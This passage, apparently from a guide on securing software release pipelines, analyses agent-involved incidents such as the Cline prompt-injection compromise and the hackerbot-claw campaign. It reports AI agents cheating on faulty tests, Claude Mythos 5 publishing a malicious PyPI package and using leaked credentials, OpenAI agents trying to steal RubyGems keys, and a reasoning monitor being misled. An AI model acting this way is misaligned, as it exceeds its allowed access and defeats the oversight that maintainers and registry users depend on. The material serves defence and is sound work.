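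These rules came with Linux 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, made no promise to enforce it. Enforcement would be difficult because an agent using a person's account can type that person's name. The line also comes from the submitter, so it doesn't show that a second person has read the code. But it does establish who is responsible for a bad change, which an approval by Copilot does not.

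### Agents that copy one another

AI approvers, like human ones, need to be independent of each other. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same flaw, and even different models can influence each other if they share information.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested that influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

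Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

If two agents each cheated 7% of the time, independently of each other, both would cheat in about 0.5% of cases (0.07 × 0.07). If the second agent saw the first one's accepted cheat and then cheated 94% of the time, both would cheat in about 6.6% of cases (0.07 × 0.94), roughly thirteen times as often. This is only a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different experiments.

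Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, although the record nearly always labelled it as rejected. So blocking a bad change is not enough if other agents can still read it and copy the method.

The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Little of the habit passed to new agents that received only written notes from an earlier agent. On a new problem, 39% of these new agents cheated, compared with 32% in the comparison group.

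Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, not release approvals, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The results show that agents doing the same work can lead one another to cheat, but not whether a reviewing agent becomes more lenient after seeing other reviewers approve bad changes. Until someone tests that, a project shouldn't assume that two agents with a shared history are two independent approvers. Ines can reduce the risk by starting the reviewing agent in a new session, without the author's conversation or the results of earlier reviews, and by choosing a different model.

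### AI review as an added check

The argument for AI review is much stronger when the review supplements human approval than when it replaces it. An AI reviewer can read every line of a change, even after reviewing many others. Anthropic's figures support the claim that AI reviewers don't tire, although they cover single commands rather than whole pull requests.

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the automatic check blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automatic check alone and 13.6% for the testers alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the automatic check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

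On these numbers, a tired person who approves commands one at a time adds very little. *The End of Code Review* (2026) draws the broad conclusion from the general strengths of AI reviewers that agents should approve most changes, while people keep the decisions on high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. *Beyond Code Generation* similarly recommends matching the amount of review to the risk, because requiring a person to read every line would limit agents to the speed of human readers.

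This is sensible for many changes, but a release of the date library belongs in the high-risk group even if it contains only a one-line fix, because it reaches every machine that installs the next update. A person can also contribute something the command test didn't measure. Engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews mattered most when they compared a change with something outside the code, such as real data. In one review, an engineer found that a test that had passed in the pipeline failed in three of five runs on their own machine. Rereading the changed lines, which an AI reviewer does well, added little.

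Ines could therefore have an AI reviewer read every change and let it block merges but not approve them. A false alarm would take some time to resolve, and a missed flaw would leave the project no worse protected than before, as long as Tomas doesn't check less carefully because the reviewer found nothing. He would get one approval request per release instead of dozens of small ones. It would show the exact commit, every file the release workflow reads, and what has changed in those files since the last version. He would approve it with a hardware key no agent can use.

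## Agents steered by outsiders, and the credentials they carry

An outsider who can steer an agent may not need to steal a credential or get an approval. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy published the classic example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to the file that held a computer company's billing records, and users could choose where it wrote some of its output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills, which the user could not have done directly.

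The date library's agent fits this definition if it sorts public bug reports and can also push code. Anyone can file a report, including strangers who can't push to the repository. If the agent treats a sentence in a stranger's report as an instruction, it pushes the stranger's change with the rights Ines gave it. The compiler could be misused only through file names, but an agent accepts requests in plain language, so an outsider can try to misuse every tool it has.

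A thief who copies Ines's GitHub token can use it from any machine, for anything within its scope, until she cancels it. A stranger who steers her agent never sees the token and can do only what the agent can and will do. But the requests come from the usual machine, and replacing the token doesn't help, because the agent receives the new one. Ines has to remove the permission being misused or stop the agent from reading strangers' text.

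Steering an agent can also lead to stolen credentials. If the agent can run commands, an outsider may get it to run a program that copies credentials, and Ines then has a theft to deal with as well. The attack on Cline probably happened this way.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. Most people use it as an extension for the code editor VS Code, which has more than 5 million installs by the company's count, but it also has a command-line version on npm. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent that used Anthropic's model Claude to reply to new issues on GitHub. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how this agent put Cline's releases at risk.

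Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title became part of the agent's instructions. The agent could also run commands and change files on its runner, although it needed neither ability to sort issues.

According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent's own workflow could read the repository and write to issues but not change the code, and it held no publishing tokens. However, it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions, and that workflow did hold publishing tokens. The TanStack attackers exploited the same kind of cache sharing three months later.

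The last weakness was that Cline did not fully separate its nightly test releases from its production releases. The nightly workflow had tokens for npm, the VS Code marketplace and OpenVSX, another store for editor extensions. Both extension stores tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used one npm package for both nightly and production versions. Anyone with a nightly token could therefore publish to every user. Cline's production workflow required a maintainer's approval, but a token holder could bypass that workflow.

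Khan reported all this privately on 1 January 2026, then followed up twice by email and once by direct message to Cline's chief executive. The only reply was a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report. Cline removed the agent's workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens.

The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline that still worked. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens and found no unauthorised releases. It was wrong about the npm token. Staff had deleted a different one, then checked the organisation's token page on npm, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one was still active.

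On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The Cline program itself was unchanged, but the new version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines, detected the release 14 minutes later, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. The Hacker News reported roughly 4,000 downloads.

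The incident did little harm, and GitHub's advisory rated it low severity, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). A malicious extension could have reached millions of code editors through automatic updates, but Cline had replaced its tokens for the two extension stores.

#### What Khan showed and what the intruder did

Khan tested only the first step, on a copy of the repository, and worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and earlier research on GitHub's cache. The public record of the intruder's actions covers different steps:

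| Step | Khan's evidence | What is known about the intruder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steer the agent | Succeeded in every test on the copy | No direct public evidence |
| Tamper with the shared cache | Inferred from the workflow files | Odd failures in the nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February fit this |
| Obtain the publishing tokens | Inferred from the workflow files | Somebody had the npm token by 17 February |
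| Publish a release | Not attempted | Version 2.3.0 on npm |

Snyk writes that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found, and The Hacker News also presents Khan's chain as what happened. This is the most likely explanation, since the nightly failures resembled those caused by a public tool that Khan had written to demonstrate cache tampering. But Khan was more careful, calling the agent the most obvious way in and saying it was unclear whether the person who caused the failures had used it. It is also unclear whether that person published version 2.3.0.

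### The account called hackerbot-claw

On 20 February 2026, three days after the unauthorised Cline release, an account called hackerbot-claw appeared on GitHub. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) found in *hackerbot-claw* that the account opened at least 12 pull requests and targeted at least seven projects in ten days, including some from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog.

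The account looked for workflows that would run outsiders' material with a project's rights. These workflows were also confused deputies, although most involved no AI. The account got its code to run in at least four projects. At awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go, the first four attempts failed. The fifth and sixth worked, and the sixth sent out a token that allowed changes to the repository.

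One target, ambient-code/platform, used Claude to review code. The account submitted a change that replaced the project's instructions to Claude with instructions to alter a file and post a false approval. Claude refused and warned the maintainers not to merge the change. It also refused a subtler second attempt.

Sharma calls this refusal the only defence that held in the whole campaign, but the workflow had a second defence, which restricted the reviewer to reading pull requests and issues and posting comments. If the reviewer had obeyed, it could have posted the false approval but could not have altered the file.

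In Khan's tests on the copy of Cline's repository, Claude did what the outsider asked every time. The two cases involved different models, instructions and attack texts, so they don't show which model is safer. But a project evidently can't rely on the model to refuse, whereas a limit on tools works however the model responds.

#### Who took the Trivy token

The worst damage was to Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. One of its workflows had a powerful access token and ran code from outsiders' pull requests. An attacker stole the token and used it to delete years of releases and replace the repository with an empty one.

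Sharma attributes the token theft to hackerbot-claw and dates it to 28 February. BoostSecurity, in *MegaGame10418*, describes an earlier attack on the same workflow by a throwaway account, shortly after midnight on 27 February, and concludes that this attack probably captured the token. Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* cites maintainers' records that support the earlier date. They show that unauthorised use of the token began at noon on 27 February, 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened the pull request that Sharma blames. One maintainer believes the two accounts are "likely the same attacker".

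#### Whether an AI agent ran the account

Several security specialists accept that the account was autonomous. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory sent to open-source projects during the campaign, calls it an autonomous attack. Upwind agrees in its *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, but suspects that a professional security tester was behind it rather than a criminal group. Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* also calls the agent autonomous, but says only that it claimed to run on Claude Opus 4.5.

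Much of the evidence that an AI agent ran the account comes from the account itself. Pillar Security notes that the account's profile automatically published a log of each attempt. The account's behaviour also fits an agent, since it tried a different method on almost every target and revised the ones that failed. But a person could have done the same with ordinary scripts and written the profile to attract attention.

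An AI agent probably did much of the work. Somebody must have created the account and set up the donation wallets, but nobody has publicly identified that person. If BoostSecurity is right about the token, another account, which showed no clear sign of using AI, took the most damaging step.

BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release had installed. OpenClaw was very popular at the time, so its appearance in both attacks is weak evidence of a link between them.

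### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy's maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but some of the old access survived, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March, an attacker used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

The attacker also tampered with two components that other projects use to run Trivy in their pipelines. Many projects refer to these components by movable version labels, as OpenAI's signing workflow did with another component. The attacker repointed 76 of the 77 labels on one component and all seven on the other to malicious code. Pipelines that used these labels ran the malicious code even though nothing in the pipelines themselves had changed. The code collected secrets before running the usual scan, so the output looked normal.

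Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but it lists one component as unsafe until almost 12 hours after the attack began. On 22 March the attacker came back, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

LiteLLM, the AI gateway that was also compromised in October, ran Trivy as a security check in its pipeline. On 24 March, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

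Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why a scanner could endanger its releases: all pipeline steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials, and the pipeline didn't pin Trivy, the scanner, to a specific version. The scanner didn't need publishing rights, but it could read the credentials of the step that did.

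LiteLLM says only that it believes there is a connection to Trivy. The timing and the exposed credentials make it plausible. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because its build specified exact dependency versions.

It is less certain that the same people were behind every link in this chain. The 19 March malware contained the name of TeamPCP, the group that Socket later suspected of the TanStack attack. Aqua warns that the name could be a false flag but finds the attribution plausible on technical grounds. Pluto Security's *The cast* (2026) quotes an interview in which TeamPCP's spokesman said that an unnamed partner had supplied the original access to Trivy. That partner could be the person behind hackerbot-claw, but no public evidence confirms this, and the spokesman is not a neutral source.

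### Malware that uses a developer's own agent

Attackers have also used agents on developers' own machines. In August 2025, malicious versions of the build tool Nx started AI coding agents on the machines that installed them and used the agents to look for credentials, according to Snyk.

The person who held the stolen Trivy token did something similar in February 2026. Robert reports that two malicious versions of Trivy's VS Code extension appeared on OpenVSX and stayed up for about 34 hours. Both versions tried to start five coding agents with their permission checks turned off and with instructions to collect and send out credentials. The second version was supposed to put the results in a repository on the victim's account. Robert found no such public repository, so the attempt may have failed.

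In both cases, the malware was already running with the developer's rights. The agent gave it no extra access but could search unfamiliar files without a detailed list of where to look.

Pluto Security found that Miasma, the variant of TeamPCP's worm that hit Red Hat, could write instructions into the settings files of 13 AI coding tools. When a developer opens an infected project, their agent may follow those instructions before any other malicious program has run on the machine. If Ines's agent uses her logged-in accounts, the worm can try to use them too.

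### Credentials that survived their replacement

At both Cline and Trivy, staff knew about the problem and believed they had replaced the exposed credentials before an attacker used one that still worked:

| Project | When staff replaced credentials | What they missed | Next misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cline | 9 February | One npm token | 17 February |
| Trivy | From 1 March | At least one credential with release rights | 19 March |
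| Trivy | After 19 March | Another way back in, not publicly explained | 22 March |

LiteLLM's October compromise was simpler, because nobody revoked a key that staff had marked for revocation in May.

Accounts differ on what went wrong at Trivy. Wiz, a cloud security company, blames credentials that nobody had replaced after the first attack. Mondoo repeats an advisory's explanation that Trivy's team replaced its credentials over a few days instead of all at once, so the attacker could have used an old token to read the new secrets.

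Suppose an intruder has a GitHub token that gives access to the date library's pipeline secrets, including an npm token. Ines replaces the npm token on Monday and the GitHub token on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the intruder uses the old GitHub token to collect the new npm token. Ines has replaced both tokens by Wednesday evening, but the intruder can still publish with the new npm token.

She should stop the pipeline and cancel every credential the intruder could have reached, starting with those that give access to others, before she creates new ones. Releases would stop for a few hours, which matters little for a library that formats dates. A company whose services depend on the same tokens may find these steps much harder.

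Ines should then test the old tokens to confirm that npm and GitHub reject them. Cline relied on a page that was supposed to list its active tokens, but the page was incomplete. Testing the exposed token directly would have revealed the mistake on the first day.

Credentials are harder to rotate when agents have picked them up informally. An agent on a laptop may use a browser login, a token in a settings file and a password that someone pasted into a conversation. Unless Ines keeps a list of the credentials each agent can reach, she may not know which ones to cancel.

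### What each remedy would have stopped

The usual first advice is to keep release secrets out of any job in which an agent reads strangers' text. Cline followed it, at least for the job itself, and was still exposed through the cache. The rule has to cover everything that the agent can alter and a release job later uses. The other remedies would have helped to different degrees:

| Remedy | Cline, February | Trivy, February | LiteLLM, March |
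| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep powerful secrets away from outsiders' material | Already in place for the agent's own job | Would have prevented the token theft | Not enough, since the scanner was considered trusted |
| Limit tools and token scope | Would have kept the agent from running commands | Would have reduced the damage | Would have hidden the publishing credentials from the scanner |
| Issue short-lived credentials for each task | Would have made the stolen token useless by 17 February | Would have made the token useless soon after the run | Would have left no stored publishing token to steal |
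| Isolate caches | Would have blocked the suspected route | No effect | No effect |

Limiting the agent's tools would have been the easiest fix at Cline. An agent that can only read an issue and post a comment might still write nonsense or insult a user, but it can't run an outsider's program. Khan recommended this limit, along with a separate package and publisher account for nightly versions, so that the nightly tokens could not publish production releases.

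A token with broad enough scope can also be used to turn off other safeguards. Pluto Security found code in Miasma that could use an administrator's token to remove a GitHub environment's rules, publish a package and then restore the rules. Ines should never give an agent an administrator's token, even for a task that seems harmless.

Short-lived credentials would have helped in all three cases, and both Cline and LiteLLM moved to trusted publishing afterwards. Such credentials do not protect a project while a compromised release job is running, as in the TanStack case. They also help less if old tokens still work, so Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, advised maintainers to disable those too.

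The narrowest credential would allow a single action, such as adding one label to one issue, but GitHub's permissions generally apply to a whole repository. Ines can come close to this limit by giving the agent no credential. The agent reads the issue and suggests a label, and an ordinary script checks that the label is on an approved list before applying it. An outsider who steers the agent can then do no more than get the wrong label applied.

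#### Separate identities for agents

Giving each agent its own account would not by itself have prevented any of these attacks. Trivy's automation already had a separate account, aqua-bot, and the attacker used it to publish the malicious version because the account had permission to publish.

A separate identity is still worth having. If the date library's agent has its own account, Ines can suspend that account without locking herself out, and she can search the records for everything the agent did.

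OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, defines a way for a token to name both a user and the service acting for that user. A registry could use such a token to record that an agent uploaded a file on Ines's behalf, or to reject all uploads by agents. But the token would not show whose instructions the agent was following, so if a stranger's bug report had steered it, the record would still name Ines and her agent.

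### GitHub's changes in 2026

The two changes GitHub made in June, after the TanStack attack, would also have closed some of the routes in these cases. The cache change, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), took effect on 26 June. It stops workflows from writing to the shared cache if they run in the context of the main branch and can be started by someone without write access to the repository. Cline's agent ran under these conditions, so the change would have blocked the route that Khan described.

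GitHub (2026) announced a change to the download step on 18 June. The change would probably have prevented the theft of the Trivy token, because the workflow involved ran code from an outsider's pull request with the project's own rights. GitHub planned to extend the change to older supported versions on 16 July.

The change doesn't protect workflows that download code in other ways or those that start when someone comments on an issue. At least three of the seven projects that hackerbot-claw targeted let anyone start such a workflow with a comment. The change automatically reaches only projects that use a movable label for each component's version, so those that follow the common advice to specify an exact version have to upgrade by hand.

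In March, GitHub (2026) published a plan for other measures, including secrets available only to a named workflow or branch, and rules on who may start a workflow and which events may trigger one. The rules were available by late July. Tying secrets to a workflow would help in a case like LiteLLM's if the scan and the release were separate workflows. If both ran in the same workflow, the scanner could still share an environment with the publishing credentials.

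GitHub also planned a firewall that controls where a runner can send data. It would operate outside the runner, so an intruder with full control of the runner could not turn it off. The firewall would have made it harder to send out the secrets stolen through Trivy. It would be less useful against an agent that an outsider has steered into misusing a permitted service, because a release job must be allowed to contact the registry.

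### How much the agents added

Many of these failures are ordinary pipeline mistakes that predate AI agents, and Khan says the same of each part of the Cline attack. Snyk compares the Cline attack with one in December 2024 on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The Ultralytics attackers exploited a badly configured workflow and published malicious packages on PyPI, without needing an agent. BoostSecurity's scanner flagged the weakness in Trivy's workflow on 29 November 2025, three months before anyone exploited it.

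The Trivy and LiteLLM attacks could have happened without agents. The Trivy workflow would have run an outsider's code whether a person or a program had submitted it, and the malicious LiteLLM versions required only a stolen credential. An agent may have made it easier for attackers to try many projects and keep adjusting failed attempts. That makes old mistakes more dangerous, because attackers will miss fewer of them, but it doesn't change how to fix them.

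The Cline case is different because the maintainers sorted issues with an agent that could run commands, which gave everyone with a GitHub account a possible way into the pipeline. If they had used a simple script that looked for words such as "crash" or "login", the shared cache and the overly broad tokens would still have been mistakes. But a properly written script would have treated an issue's title only as text to search, so an outsider would have needed another way in.

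The agent therefore added the first step of the attack, and older mistakes made that step dangerous. Ordinary precautions would have contained it if the maintainers had recognised that outsiders could run code through the agent. Maintainers can easily overlook this risk because projects have accepted bug reports from strangers for decades without giving those strangers any control over a release.

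## Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent can misuse its legitimate access even when no outsider has steered it. Suppose Ines tells the date library's agent to release version 2.4.1 tonight, but one test keeps failing because it needs an outside service that is offline. The agent could report the problem and stop. It could also delete the test, or search the runner for a token that bypasses the check, and then release the library as asked, though Ines would never have allowed either method.

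An agent that goes beyond its instructions serves its operator's goal by means the operator didn't intend, so keeping strangers' text away from it doesn't help. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the agent serves an outsider's goal, as it probably did at Cline. A faulty script usually stops when a step fails, but an agent may look for a way around the failure and find a different one each time. AI companies call this kind of conduct misalignment, which Fortune (2026) explains as an AI system's failure to follow human intentions.

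Two incidents in 2026 involved agents of this kind and a public package registry.

### A malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test of how well Claude Mythos 5 could attack computer systems. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and it ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to its prompt, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the prompt set no limits on where it could look. The test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, was mistakenly connected to the real internet.

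A document in the exercise told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. It spent most of the run trying to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet around it was simulated.

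Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour. The model was preparing another when its session timed out.

The model registered a new PyPI account and used an unclaimed package name, which anyone may do. It used no project's release credentials, so controls on who can release an existing package did not apply. The registry's scanning was the defence that worked.

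#### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July 2026, Anthropic called this incident and two others "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic said the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the systems they attacked were simulated.

In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. It now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish the task).

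To test for bias, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of the replays, roughly as often as without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the planned upload, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, the model looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

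This is more worrying for release control than a simple misunderstanding, which better information would correct. In these replays, better information mostly changed what the model wrote rather than what it did.

In another incident from the July report, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When researchers replayed the run from that point for the September assessment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the encouraging original outcome may have been luck.

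These findings come from the company that made the models, and AI graders classified most of the replays. A replay starts partway through a run that has already gone wrong, which may make further misconduct more likely. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident so that others could examine it, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

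### The RubyGems uploads

RubyGems, the main package registry for the Ruby language, received more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May 2026 from what appeared to be a large number of bots. It closed registration for new users on 12 May, removed more than 500 packages as malicious the next day and reopened registration on 16 May. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported at the time that the target seemed to be the registry itself rather than its users.

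Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the uploads to agents that OpenAI was running internally. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as the author, but anyone could have typed those letters. An overlap with an earlier incident is better evidence. A further 83 packages appeared on 18 June. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the June agents accessed 49 of the same files as agents that had earlier taken over a German wiki. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the wiki agents were its own.

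*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this evidence is circumstantial and that RubyGems says it can't tell who wrote the packages. But OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved. It said the agents used the platform to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026).

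The tasks look benign. Many of the packages collected meeting calendars and agendas that London councils had published on their websites. The method looks less benign, because the agents got a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages to run their code and fetch the pages for them. Willison (2026) points out in a blog post about the report that an agent had left a comment in one package describing the code as a "malicious crawler".

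The agents also tried to steal other users' API keys through a flaw in the registry that was unknown at the time. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the agents succeeded. Depending on its scope, a RubyGems key can let its holder upload new versions of the owner's packages, so a successful theft could have given the agents release authority over other people's software. Nothing suggests that their task required this. The researchers saw only the public packages, not the agents' reasoning, so they can't say why the agents chose this approach.

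### From these incidents to a release pipeline

An agent with release authority that exceeded its instructions would still pass the usual checks on signatures, identity and provenance. The argument that such an agent would defeat controls built against outsiders has three premises:

1. Agents behave this way in routine work and not only in tests.
2. The agent has the rights it needs to release something, or can get them.
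3. The controls that organisations use against their own staff would not catch it.

#### Whether the conduct carries over

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have additional safeguards. This is a fair point about Mythos 5, which was told to break into something, but it is less reassuring about the RubyGems agents, which were looking up public documents. OpenAI said they were in a training run and that such agents usually write reports or fill in spreadsheets. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) also mentions OpenAI agents that cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported further cases of agents treating restrictions as obstacles, and some of these cases occurred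 outside tests.

A blocked task may do more than an order to attack to make an agent exceed its instructions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when given a great deal of time on a task that might be impossible. Anthropic's experiments support this. Its internal research model began attacking outside systems after its assigned target had shut down. When the researchers added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four steps of losing the target in every replay.

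Release tasks often get blocked. Tests fail, registries go offline, or Tomas goes to bed without approving version 2.4.1. An agent told to finish that night may treat the missing approval as another technical fault to work around. Ines can reduce this risk with little effort by telling the agent to stop and report when it can't proceed, and by never making a release the only acceptable result.

The rate at which agents go wrong is hard to estimate. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins at real organisations. At that rate, a project that released once a day would average one such run every 64 years, while 23,500 such projects would together average about one a day. The rate is a poor guide to other settings, because the tests instructed the models to hack, which probably made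 break-ins more common, and the count leaves out smaller violations, such as deleting a failing test. Anthropic's first search also missed a seventh run.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to rule out harmful actions. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do to a real registry.

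The first premise is therefore plausible for agents that take shortcuts around a failing test or a late approval, but there is much less evidence that an agent would publish malware during ordinary release work.

#### Whether the agent would have the rights

In both incidents, the agents uploaded packages from new accounts. An agent that can only do that can't change the date library, however hard it tries. It could publish a package with a similar name, as anyone could.

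An agent's ability to release an existing package depends mainly on the access its operators give it, and some operators grant access as freely as LiteLLM did with its owner's token. In some projects, an agent needs only permission to push tags to make a release.

Agents can also acquire rights that nobody gave them. Mythos 5 used credentials that a scanner had leaked, and the RubyGems agents tried to get other users' keys. Anthropic had earlier seen another model, Claude Mythos Preview, use low-level access to running programs to search for user credentials. If the agent can reach a publishing token, the second premise holds even if Ines has told it only to write changelogs.

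#### Whether insider controls would catch it

Organisations have long guarded against trusted people who misuse their access. They limit what each person can do, require approval from several parties, keep records and watch for unusual behaviour. These controls don't depend on the insider being human. If the date library uses staged publishing and only Tomas can approve a release, the agent can't publish a release on its own, whatever its reasons.

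The premise is more often true when a project treats the agent as a tool rather than a member of staff. Projects exempt automation from review, let the agent use a maintainer's account, or store both approvers' tokens where it can read them. They would be unlikely to do the same for a new employee. Ines can give an agent release rights in an afternoon, whereas Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years before shipping the backdoor.

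Monitoring is less certain than approval. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents from the July report. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Anthropic already knew what had happened when it ran these tests, so the monitors may do worse on an incident nobody has anticipated.

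The failure matters for release pipelines because an agent usually explains its changes, and an AI reviewer or a tired maintainer may accept an explanation such as "this test is obsolete." A rule that blocks any release with a failed test applies whatever the explanation, as long as the agent can't edit the rule.

### How an agent differs from a human insider

Insider controls were designed with people in mind, and some of their assumptions fit agents badly.

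On 18 June, the RubyGems agents uploaded 83 packages in three hours, or about one every two minutes. A person with a script could upload faster, but would have to rewrite the script whenever the registry blocked it. An agent can make those changes itself and keep going all night. The steps before an upload may be slower. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions to publish its package, so a watchful operator would have had many chances to intervene. Other systems installed the package soon after it became public. An alert that nobody reads until office hours is of little use against either a fast upload or hours of overnight work.

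Copies of one model share the same tendencies and can meet the same trigger at the same time, so several may misbehave together. It would be surprising if all of a company's human release managers turned dishonest on the same day. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same exercise. If npm went down on a busy evening, agents in thousands of projects might be unable to complete a release. Even a rare response to that situation could then appear in several projects at once.

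**Deterrence.** A person who publishes malware from an employer's account risks dismissal and prosecution. An agent has no career or freedom to lose, although it also has no debts or grudges, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. For an agent, operators have to rely on training and instructions. Anthropic measured how long one instruction kept its effect by replaying Mythos 5's run near its harmful actions, with a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope:

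| Steps between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A rule that Ines writes at the start of a long session may therefore have little effect by the time the agent reaches the upload. She could have the workflow repeat the rule right before any step that affects a release. The model still carried on in one replay out of ten despite such a reminder, so a reminder can't replace a limit on the credential. The wording also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence is a claim that may be false.

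Operators can keep a transcript of everything an agent read, wrote and did. Investigators can also restart a run at a chosen point and change one fact, as Anthropic did, which nobody can do with an employee. Records of people's actions are often much poorer. In September 2025, a dispute arose at Ruby Central, the nonprofit behind RubyGems, over a former maintainer's access to its systems. Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* examines concerns that this access had continued after the organisation removed administrative rights from several accounts. In an October 2025 blog post, the former maintainer describes locking down the cloud account to protect it from what looked like a possible takeover. According to Ruby Central, an independent audit couldn't resolve the matter because key logs were no longer available.

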